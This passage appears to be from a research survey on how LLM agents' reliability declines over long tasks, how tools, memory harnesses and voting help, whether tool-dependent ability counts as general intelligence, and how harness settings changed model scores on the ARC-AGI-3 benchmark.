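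The decline also depends on the kind of work. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, with thinking turned off. The model had to number each record, add two figures and report any record it had seen before. In 20 runs it never lost count. Its error rate in recognising repeats rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to about 1.1% in the second. Some repeats in the second half were harder to spot because they came 150 or 300 records after the original, and the model also began to report new records as repeats.

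Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Its chance of success is then $p^t$, with $t$ counted in those minutes instead of steps. By 2026 he had concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data can't show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

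Suppose an agent makes errors on 5% of the steps in half its tasks and on 0.1% of the steps in the other half. At the start, the average risk is about 2.6% per step. After 50 steps, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most surviving attempts are on easy ones, and the average risk is about 0.5%, even though the risk within each task has not changed. The paper recommends running the same task many times instead of averaging across different tasks.

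*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that success often falls faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of its short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The average over all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts $0.763^4$, or about 34%. That comparison is rough because it averages over different models, and the long tasks differed from the short ones in more than length. The formula is still useful as a baseline, but it predicts the success of any particular model poorly.

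Tasks with more steps remain harder for the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that simulates three-dimensional scenes, including chains of events in which each event mechanically causes the next. On one such task, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, run in Anthropic's coding harness, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding harness, Codex CLI. The weights were the same, so the difference came from the harness, but the result doesn't show which part of it helped.

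### One program in place of many steps

Tools can reduce the number of steps that a model has to get right. In the Boolean-circuit experiments by Koplow and colleagues, the deepest problems required roughly 4,000 small evaluations by hand. A model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would get all of them right only about 2% of the time. If it instead writes a program to do the evaluations, and the program is correct 95% of the time, it succeeds about 95% of the time, whether there are 40 evaluations or 4,000.

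Koplow and colleagues based their test on a theory that treats reasoning as a search, in which a model proposes the next step and a checker accepts or rejects it. If each proposal has a chance $\gamma$ of being correct and proposals are independent, the model needs about $1/\gamma$ proposals per step. The search stays practical over a long problem as long as $\gamma$ stays well above zero. With code, Claude Opus 4.8 would rarely need a second proposal on these circuits, whereas random guessing would take about 220.

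The program also makes errors less independent. A person adding 1,000 receipts might misread a few of them, but a program that reads the wrong column gets all of them wrong. And many steps can't be written as a program. Sinha and colleagues point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a tool, and that a model must also choose and call tools reliably.

### Checks that come from outside the model

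Tools can also expose errors that the model would otherwise build on. An interpreter may report an undefined function, a test may fail, or a screenshot may show that a click missed. This feedback can serve as the check in the 69-step example, as long as the model notices the error and fixes it.

To test how much an outside observation helps, Serval added 10 to the record number in the model's last answer partway through the ledger task. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. He then repeated the experiment with a short reminder of the correct number before each later message. All 20 runs returned to the right count, typically after one step and always within two.

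The experimenter, who knew the right number, gave the reminder, so the result is a best case for checking. A real agent could get the same information from a program that counts the records. The result fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models gained little from rechecking their own totals. A model that rechecks its own work can repeat the original mistake, while a program's count does not depend on what the model wrote before.

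Feedback takes up space in the context, so adding more can hurt performance. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. Giving the model a list of the codes it had already seen reduced its errors in spotting repeats, but also made it lose count in every run. A harness that returns thousands of lines of program output may therefore help with one part of a task and disrupt another.

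According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation METR attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery, rather than to reasoning or tool use alone.

### Data kept in variables

Files and variables can hold information that would otherwise have to stay in the model's context. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) extends this to the user's prompt, which the harness stores as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to read parts of the prompt, and that code can call another language model on any part.

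Suppose a user supplies 10,000 customer messages and asks how many are complaints. The model could write:

```python
labels = []
for message in messages:
    labels.append(ask_model("Is this a complaint? yes/no\n" + message))
answer = labels.count("yes")
```

Each call processes one message in a fresh context, so a mistake on one message can't affect the next. Python stores and counts the labels. The main model receives only a short summary of what the code printed, and it can return the final answer directly from a variable without copying it.

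A compacted summary of the messages would not be enough here, because every message counts.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of giving GPT-5 long inputs on four tests. CodeQA has questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify almost every entry in a long list. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition. The table shows the scores out of 100.

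| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no calls to another model | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, with calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents total at least six million tokens and its context window holds 272,000. Putting the documents in a file was enough to fix this, and OpenCode slightly outscored the recursive method. The compaction result is probably too low, because the researchers saved money by using the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries.

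GPT-5 scored almost nothing on OOLONG-Pairs, even though the inputs are only about 32,000 tokens long and it could read them in full. The task is difficult because of the number of pairs involved. A list of 500 entries contains 124,750 pairs, and a short loop in code can go through all of them.

On OOLONG, storing the input in a variable without allowing calls to another model lowered the score from 44 to 36. The variable holds the data reliably, but deciding what each entry means takes a language model. Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder, which they also tested, fall back on keyword rules when it could not call another model.

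The method can also make a model worse at some kinds of problems. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that require long chains of reasoning, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Chess rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, mathematics rose to 32.0% and computer science to 46.0%. Without the hints, the model had evidently divided the problems badly, and accurate execution couldn't make up for that.

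### Errors that come with the tools

Even an exact tool returns the wrong result if the model gives it the wrong arguments. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a piece of text into a 128-bit code. The tools did all the arithmetic correctly, but each did only one small operation, so the model had to make 196 calls in order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next. A single call to a standard library would have done the whole job, but the test deliberately left the ordering and copying to the model.

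With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs never finished, including some development runs that the researchers stopped. In the failed runs, the first error came when the model passed on a wrong number, which made every later result wrong. Most often, the model had put the four numbers in the wrong order. Several runs also skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, so the errors were not independent.

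The harness also affected the result. Success collapsed when it removed the model's reasoning after each call. Putting the same reasoning in the model's visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Models did well without their old reasoning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but each turn required a complete answer, whereas in the MD5 test the model was always partway through a single task.

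A model may also misread or ignore what a tool returns. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes logs from long programming sessions in which agents reread files and repeated calls that had already failed. Each repetition adds text to the context and leaves less room for useful information. With the recursive method, a faulty program can also pass its errors on to the models it calls. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 26.0 when the models it called could make further calls. GPT-5 made fewer such errors and scored about the same either way.

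Weak tests miss errors and give false confidence. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) examined failures in long data-analysis sessions. The share involving problems such as forgetting earlier information or using the wrong version of a result ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for another model. In the largest group, the model did the current turn's work correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. For example, if an agent accidentally removes half the customers from a table and later computes an average, the code runs and a test of the averaging step passes.

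Some errors, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be repaired even if a check finds them, because each decision carries its consequences forward, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, and one in 20 of those errors can't be repaired. Even if a later check repairs all the others, 0.05% of steps still go permanently wrong, so the model can complete at most about 1,386 steps with a 50% chance of success. A check before the action, such as asking the user to confirm the recipient, can raise that limit, but a better check afterward can't.

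### A million steps by voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a model without tools on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning. Its error rate was around one in 1,000 moves, so by the simple formula its chance of finishing without a mistake was about one in $10^{456}$.

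The harness called the model separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting positions. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk, so the model could use the previous move to work out whether to move it next. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also asked for the solution in short stages, but they did not tell the model where it was in the plan, and it failed at about eight disks.

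The harness asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, the chance of accepting the right move is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.999$ and $k=2$, the harness accepts about one wrong move in a million, so it has only a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. With $k=3$, the error rate falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of success rises to about 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a task of a billion steps would need $k=4$.

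Meyerson and colleagues used $k=3$, and the system solved the puzzle without a single error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they were somewhat correlated. One move needed 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, reasoning that a model that rambles or breaks the format is probably confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time. Discarding suspect answers greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

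Voting helped much less in two of the other experiments. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on each turn improved Gemma 3's results only slightly. All the votes came from a model reading the same long history, errors included, while each call in the million-step system started fresh. Pai and Xian replaced their arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model, and a vote among three answers corrected most of the copy's arithmetic errors. It did not stop the main model from passing on wrong numbers, because that happened before the vote.

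Although the model had no tools, the software around it stored the position of the disks, passed it from call to call, counted the votes and rejected suspect answers. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that, for this puzzle, the system is far more expensive than a short Python program that prints the same moves. Voting would be more useful for steps that need a language model's judgement, such as classifying a customer's message, provided the model gives the right answer more often than any other.

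The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. They also report promising results from early experiments in which models divided up large multiplications themselves. For most long projects, nobody can list the steps in advance, and most of the votes may go to a wrong next step.

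## Does ability that depends on tools count as general intelligence?

Meyerson and colleagues' harness carried a small model through a million-move puzzle that the model could not have finished alone. Whether success of this kind counts towards general intelligence depends on what is being claimed. People often run three claims together:

- Tool use is part of general intelligence, so a system that can't use tools lacks something.
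- Tools are a means of extending general intelligence, as a telescope extends eyesight.
- Learning to use an unfamiliar tool is evidence of general intelligence.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others. A telescope lets an astronomer see further without becoming part of the eye. Learning to drive a forklift in an afternoon might show that a person learns quickly, even if driving forklifts isn't part of intelligence.

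### Tools as a means

The least disputed claim is that tools extend intelligence. On this view, a system is more general if it can do a wider range of tasks, so tools make the system more general by letting the model do tasks it can't do alone.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance across a range of tasks measures skill rather than intelligence. Developers, he says, can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making it any better at handling something new. He accepts that external resources make people more general. People cope badly with problems that need a large working memory, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, and he grants that outside aids help incrementally.

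Tools extend what a model can do on some tasks but not on others. Claude Opus 4.8 needed Python to solve Koplow and colleagues' deeper circuits, while Cheng and colleagues' untrained Qwen3 models lost accuracy when offered Python.

The conclusion is about the model and its tools together, and it leaves open whether the model itself has become more intelligent. Researchers can measure the model alone or the combined system. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profile AI systems on 18 capabilities and match them to the demands of jobs. They note that the same method could profile a person and an AI working as a pair. An employer may need only this combined profile.

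### Ten abilities and a hidden gap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the main sceptical case. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each, using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities based on more than a century of test results.

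| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Tool use is not one of the ten abilities. The closest item is a small test of how quickly a system moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse. However, choosing a tool and reading its output would draw on planning, reading and other abilities that are included.

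Both models get full marks for arithmetic, which this definition limits to basic operations and word problems. It doesn't test multiplication of numbers as large as 48,271,936 and 73,915,482, so using Python for that calculation doesn't mask a gap under this definition.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strong ability or an outside aid to make up for a weak ability, so the system looks more general than it is. One example is giving a model a very long context because it can't store anything permanently. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Another example is external search, which they say makes up for two separate weaknesses.

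One weakness is imprecise recall, where a model can give a false answer even though the correct fact was in its training data. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on the part of the retrieval test that checks for invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the other weakness, the lack of a lasting memory of experience, more serious. A model with frozen weights doesn't retain what a user told it last week or what it learned from yesterday's mistakes. Developers can let it search private documents, but in their view this is looking up facts in a database and no substitute for learning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

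Here is the argument with an objection to each step:

| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| General intelligence means having the range of abilities of a well-educated adult. | Chollet would ask how efficiently the system learns, which a list of existing abilities doesn't settle. |
| Accurate recall and lasting memory are among those abilities. | The list comes from tests of people, and a machine might divide the work differently. |
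| Search improves answers without supplying either ability. | If the system saves notes on its experience and consults them later, search may be doing the work of memory. |
| A score obtained with search therefore overstates how general the model is. | It overstates what the model can do alone. It may be accurate for the model and search tool together. |

Most of the disagreement is about the step concerning what search supplies, which is more convincing for experience than for recall. A date is equally correct whether it came from the model's weights or a web page. But a search tool can return only what somebody wrote down, and an engineer who has spent a year on a large program has usually learned more than the notes contain, including which parts tend to break and which warnings to ignore.

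Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score can also hide serious weaknesses. A system with no long-term memory storage would be severely impaired but could still score 90%, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

### A model with a ready-made solver

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has seen. Suppose two models with the same prior knowledge both learn to use a new database correctly 90% of the time, one after five practice queries and the other after 500. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is more intelligent, at least on tasks like these.

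Chollet's paper predates tool-calling models, but one of its examples fits them closely. An engineer works out how to solve an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. The program answers correctly, yet he says that the only intelligence here is the engineer's, and that the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

His formal setup separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and generates programs. During evaluation, the program has to handle new situations. In one of his illustrations, the intelligent system is software that looks at a puzzle from ARC, his collection of grid puzzles, and writes a skill program to solve it.

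This makes the origin of a solver more important than where it runs. If a developer supplies a finished Tower of Hanoi function and the model calls it with 15 disks, the model deserves credit only for recognising that the function fits. If the model writes the function itself but has seen it hundreds of times in training, much of its success is due to that experience. If it meets an unfamiliar puzzle, infers the rule from a few examples and writes a program that works on new cases, it has done what Chollet's intelligent system does, even if Python runs the program.

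Koplow and colleagues' circuits fall somewhere between the last two cases, because the circuits were new but the algebra for solving them was not.

Chollet also wants tests to state exactly what knowledge they assume, and he would not use them to compare people with systems that have more knowledge built in. A solver that a model can call as a tool is built-in knowledge of this kind, so a fair comparison would have to disclose or remove it.

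### What an unfamiliar tool can show

Chollet's definition also supports the claim that learning an unfamiliar tool is evidence of intelligence. The argument needs three premises.

The first is that intelligence shows in how efficiently a system learns things it was not prepared for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A sign is enough here, because the argument needs only evidence of intelligence.

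Using an unfamiliar tool also has to require learning, but often it requires very little. ToolLLaMA, for example, had documentation for each new API and had practiced on thousands of others. A tool with an undocumented quirk would test learning better. If a search function silently ignored every word after the fifth, researchers could count how many queries failed before a model started writing shorter ones.

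The argument also holds only if quick learning with one tool predicts quick learning elsewhere. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which now include ARC-AGI-3, put Chollet's definition into practice, but according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), they risk measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Tests built from unfamiliar APIs would run the same risk.

Animal tool use suggests that using a tool is not, by itself, a reliable sign of intelligence. Some digger wasps pack soil over a burrow with a pebble held in their jaws, as part of a largely fixed nesting routine. New Caledonian crows are more flexible. They make hooked tools from twigs, and in experiments some have used a short stick to fetch a longer one that could reach food.

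In 2002 a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out a small bucket of food. This looked like invention, but researchers later found that wild-caught crows of the same species bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been adapting an existing habit. Comparative psychologists therefore vary the problem and see whether the animal adjusts. The code repairs that Feng and colleagues called emergent may also be adaptations of something the model had already learned.

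Tool use may also impress people partly because it looks human. Chollet observes that people are reluctant to credit other creatures with intelligence, and do so only when the behaviour resembles their own, as language and tool use do. They overlook complex, adaptable behaviour they can't relate to, such as octopus camouflage.

### Otto's notebook

The claim that tool use is part of intelligence can mean that skill with tools belongs on a list like the one above or, more radically, that the tool itself is part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue for the more radical claim about people in *The Extended Mind*.

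Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. They say the same of pen and paper in long multiplication.

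Clark and Chalmers then turn from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

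Not every written record qualifies. They identify four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He trusts it automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

They are unsure whether the last is necessary. The Internet, they say, probably fails on several counts for most people.

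In their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse extended-mind theorists of inferring that an object is part of someone's thinking because it interacts closely with the thinker. They illustrate the mistake with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also point out that nerve cells trigger muscles without being part of them.

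| Step in the extended-mind argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Whether a process counts as cognitive depends on what it does, wherever it happens. | Adams and Aizawa say it depends on what kind of process it is. Thinking involves states whose meaning doesn't come from social convention, unlike the words in a notebook. |
| Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. | The likeness is loose. Human memory follows psychological laws that notebooks don't. |
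| The notebook is therefore part of Otto's mind. | Close and reliable interaction doesn't make one thing part of another. |

The charge about coupling is less damaging than it sounds, because Clark and Chalmers rely on the claim that the notebook plays the role of memory, and a rock that Otto always carried would not. Adams and Maher (a different Adams) also deny in *Cognitive Spread* that the main argument commits this fallacy, though they would require the whole system to take responsibility for what its symbols mean. The deeper dispute is about what makes a process cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no settled answer.

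The argument has another gap when applied to AI. Otto already has a mind, and the question is how far it extends, but we can't assume that a language model has one when its intelligence is in dispute. Adams and Aizawa's standard could exclude the model along with its tools, because they count personal computers among the devices that process information differently from brains.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two of Clark and Chalmers's arguments. The first is about processing and might cover a calculator that someone always carries. The second is about beliefs and uses the example of a notebook. A code interpreter resembles the calculator, and a search index resembles the notebook.

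A web index is a poor match for Otto's notebook because the model decides each time whether to search, and it never approved the contents. It also shouldn't trust them automatically, since pages can be wrong or contain hidden instructions. A notes file that the model writes for itself comes closer, especially if the harness loads it at the start of every session.

### When the tool breaks

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, looks for a position between these two. Responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, he distinguishes contortion, in which an aid replaces a missing ability, from compensation, in which it extends an ability the system already has. He argues that people's tools count as compensation because the benefit persists across sessions, transfers to new situations and remains if a tool breaks. Someone whose calculator fails can keep working, but less efficiently.

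Reynolds proposes testing a system with its aids intact, then with damaged aids (for example, a database with 30% of its entries corrupted or missing), then with none. If performance falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step, the aid looks like compensation. A drop of more than 30 points when the aids are damaged, or a near-total collapse when they are removed, suggests contortion. One of his imaginary systems scores 80%, 70% and 65% on retrieval across the three tests, and another 80%, 45% and 20%. He presents these figures as illustrations and did not test any models.

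The thresholds need revising. Elsewhere he predicts that switching off a compensating search tool will lower the retrieval score by less than 10 points, but in his own good example the score falls by 15.

He also checks whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives, using the correlation $r$ between the ten ability scores before and after the change:

$$\text{profile stability}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

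A result above 0.7 is good and one below 0.5 signals collapse. But a result below 0.5 requires a negative correlation, so the system must tend to become weak in the areas where it was strong. Suppose search raised GPT-5's retrieval score from 4 to 9 in the table above, and removing search then cut that score to zero while the other nine stayed the same. Then $r\approx0.69$ and the stability score is about 0.84, so the system would pass this part of the test despite losing all its recall.

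Reynolds also objects to equal weights, because he thinks a system that retains nothing lacks something essential to general intelligence. Yet his illustrative weights give long-term memory storage 7% instead of 10%. His weights raise GPT-5's total score from 57% to about 64%. He relies on a separate test of durable learning to detect the missing memory.

The removal test also conflicts with the extended-mind view. Clark and Chalmers expect performance to fall when a thinking system loses an external part, just as it would after the loss of part of the brain. Otto would do very badly without his notebook, as would most people asked to multiply two eight-digit numbers without pen and paper. A large drop shows that a system depends on a tool, which is useful to know if the tool might fail, but it can't show that the ability was never real.

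### A code interpreter and a search index

A model with a code interpreter can fairly easily retain its ability between sessions, because the skill of writing programs is in its weights, even though variables may be lost when a session ends. The skill also transfers across tasks. Models have used it on competition problems, puzzles and circuits, although it helps little when no program can express the task.

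How well they cope without the interpreter varies enormously. The table compares earlier results, in per cent, with and without code.

| Model and task | With code | Without code | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRICE-30B, BeyondAIME | 82.5 | 71.0 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5, hardest BeyondBench set | 67.2 | 50.3 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, circuits at depth 127 | 98 | 3 | 95 |

These comparisons skip Reynolds's middle stage, but the first two drops are small enough to pass. The circuit result would fail no matter how a middle stage divided the loss. The same tool can therefore be compensation on one task and contortion on another, so a single label for "a model with Python" would be misleading. On the circuits, Opus still had to work out what to compute, so Chollet would have reason to credit it for the program even though it couldn't do the work without the tool.

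A Python interpreter that returns wrong results might be a bigger problem for a model than a missing one. The model can try again or say that it failed when Python reports an error, but it may copy a wrong number into its answer if no error appears. A fuller test would corrupt some outputs and measure whether the model notices, perhaps by checking whether the result is a plausible size.

A search index also persists, but it stores documents, and a public web index contains nothing about last week's conversation. Search transfers to any subject that someone has written about. Without it, a model that already knows the subject may do nearly as well, while one asked about today's exchange rate can only guess. Houliston and colleagues' models that had learned to query a database would be unable to answer questions about unfamiliar people without it. That dependence is extreme, but a company is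 unlikely to want its model to memorise every customer's address instead.

Reynolds's test of durable learning is harder for such a system. A researcher teaches it something, checks that it has learned it, then asks again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, with no tools or earlier context. A model with frozen weights will retain almost nothing, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint that search hides the lack of a lasting memory. If the test allowed a notes file, the same model might recall the item perfectly. Otto's results would also depend on whether he could use his notebook, so the test can't show whether the notebook, or the model's file, is part of the system being tested.

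## 2026: the same models with different memory and tools on ARC-AGI-3

Reynolds proposed testing a system with its aids intact, then damaged, then removed, but he did not run the test. In 2026 several teams ran something close to it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded. They kept a model's weights the same and changed what it could remember between moves, or gave it a code interpreter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored anywhere from 13% to 95% on the same games.

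### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. On each turn, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions. The player gets no explanation of what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one action turns a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

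ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize withholds the rest and tests commercial models on a set it calls semi-private, because the games have to pass through the companies' servers.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

$$\text{level score}=\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

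Suppose the human baseline for a level is 10 actions. A model that takes 12 scores 69%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns no extra credit. Later levels carry more weight because they demand a deeper understanding of the game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. Counting actions roughly applies Chollet's definition of intelligence, since every action gives the player a little more experience.

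A score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person would get. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the human baseline was the second-best of ten people playing a game for the first time, and OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one.

No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of these two models' attempts in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Opus had seen a bucket turn and paint pour by its sixth step, but it never combined the two into a plan. In another, it finished the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then kept that idea on the second level, where it no longer worked. GPT-5.5,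 by contrast, named the right rule in a game about reflections, then drifted off into theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### What the Standard harness keeps

ARC Prize's official harness, now called the Standard harness, gives every model the same prompt and a text version of the grid. The model replies with exactly one action. It has no code interpreter or web search, because ARC Prize's testing policy leaves such tools off unless they are declared for a test. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward through the game.

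In July, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still read its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but once the text passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit left room for about 40 grids, while a long game can take several hundred moves.

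ARC Prize chose a minimal interface because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software around it. Testing with Duke University had shown how much those people could contribute. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that researchers had built by hand for that game, but zero with the same harness on a game they hadn't prepared for. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize also concluded from this that the text format was not what held models back, since Opus could play well once people had supplied the strategy.

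### Sol keeps its train of thought

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol, a model it credits with solving long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol on the 25 public games with two changes to the harness. The changed harness kept the model's private reasoning in the context from one move to the next and used compaction instead of deleting the oldest messages.

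Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation. OpenAI observed that Sol followed more coherent strategies and spent less time thinking before each action, because it no longer had to work out the game again every turn. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had got past the first level under the official harness.

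As in Pai and Xian's MD5 test, the model was partway through a long task at every step, so losing its earlier reasoning hurt its performance.

Forgetting may also explain some of the behaviour that ARC Prize had described as weak reasoning. A model that can't remember why it rejected Tetris has some reason to consider it again. Forgetting can't explain why Opus held on to its mistaken idea about clicking for too long, and keeping more of the model's reasoning could even make such an idea harder to abandon.

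Chollet largely accepted the result. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue" but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

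The comparison in that headline is unreliable because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, from the same month, comes from the semi-private games under the official harness. One score can't easily be converted into the other. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games.

### Astra with two kinds of memory

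When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games under both conditions. It named the second one the Provider Adapter harness. Like OpenAI's July setup, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores in per cent, with the cost of each run in US dollars:

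| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26,098 | 17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37,317 | 18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40,705 | 18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48,090 | 19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38,166 | 21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49,791 | 23,457 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. A loss of that size would count as contortion under Reynolds's thresholds, although the aid here is the model's record of its own thinking.

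Under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize does not explain why, and it runs each setting only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. With private reasoning turned off, the model may also work through more of the problem in its visible reply, where that work can become a note. With low reasoning, it may do that work in private, and the harness then discards it.

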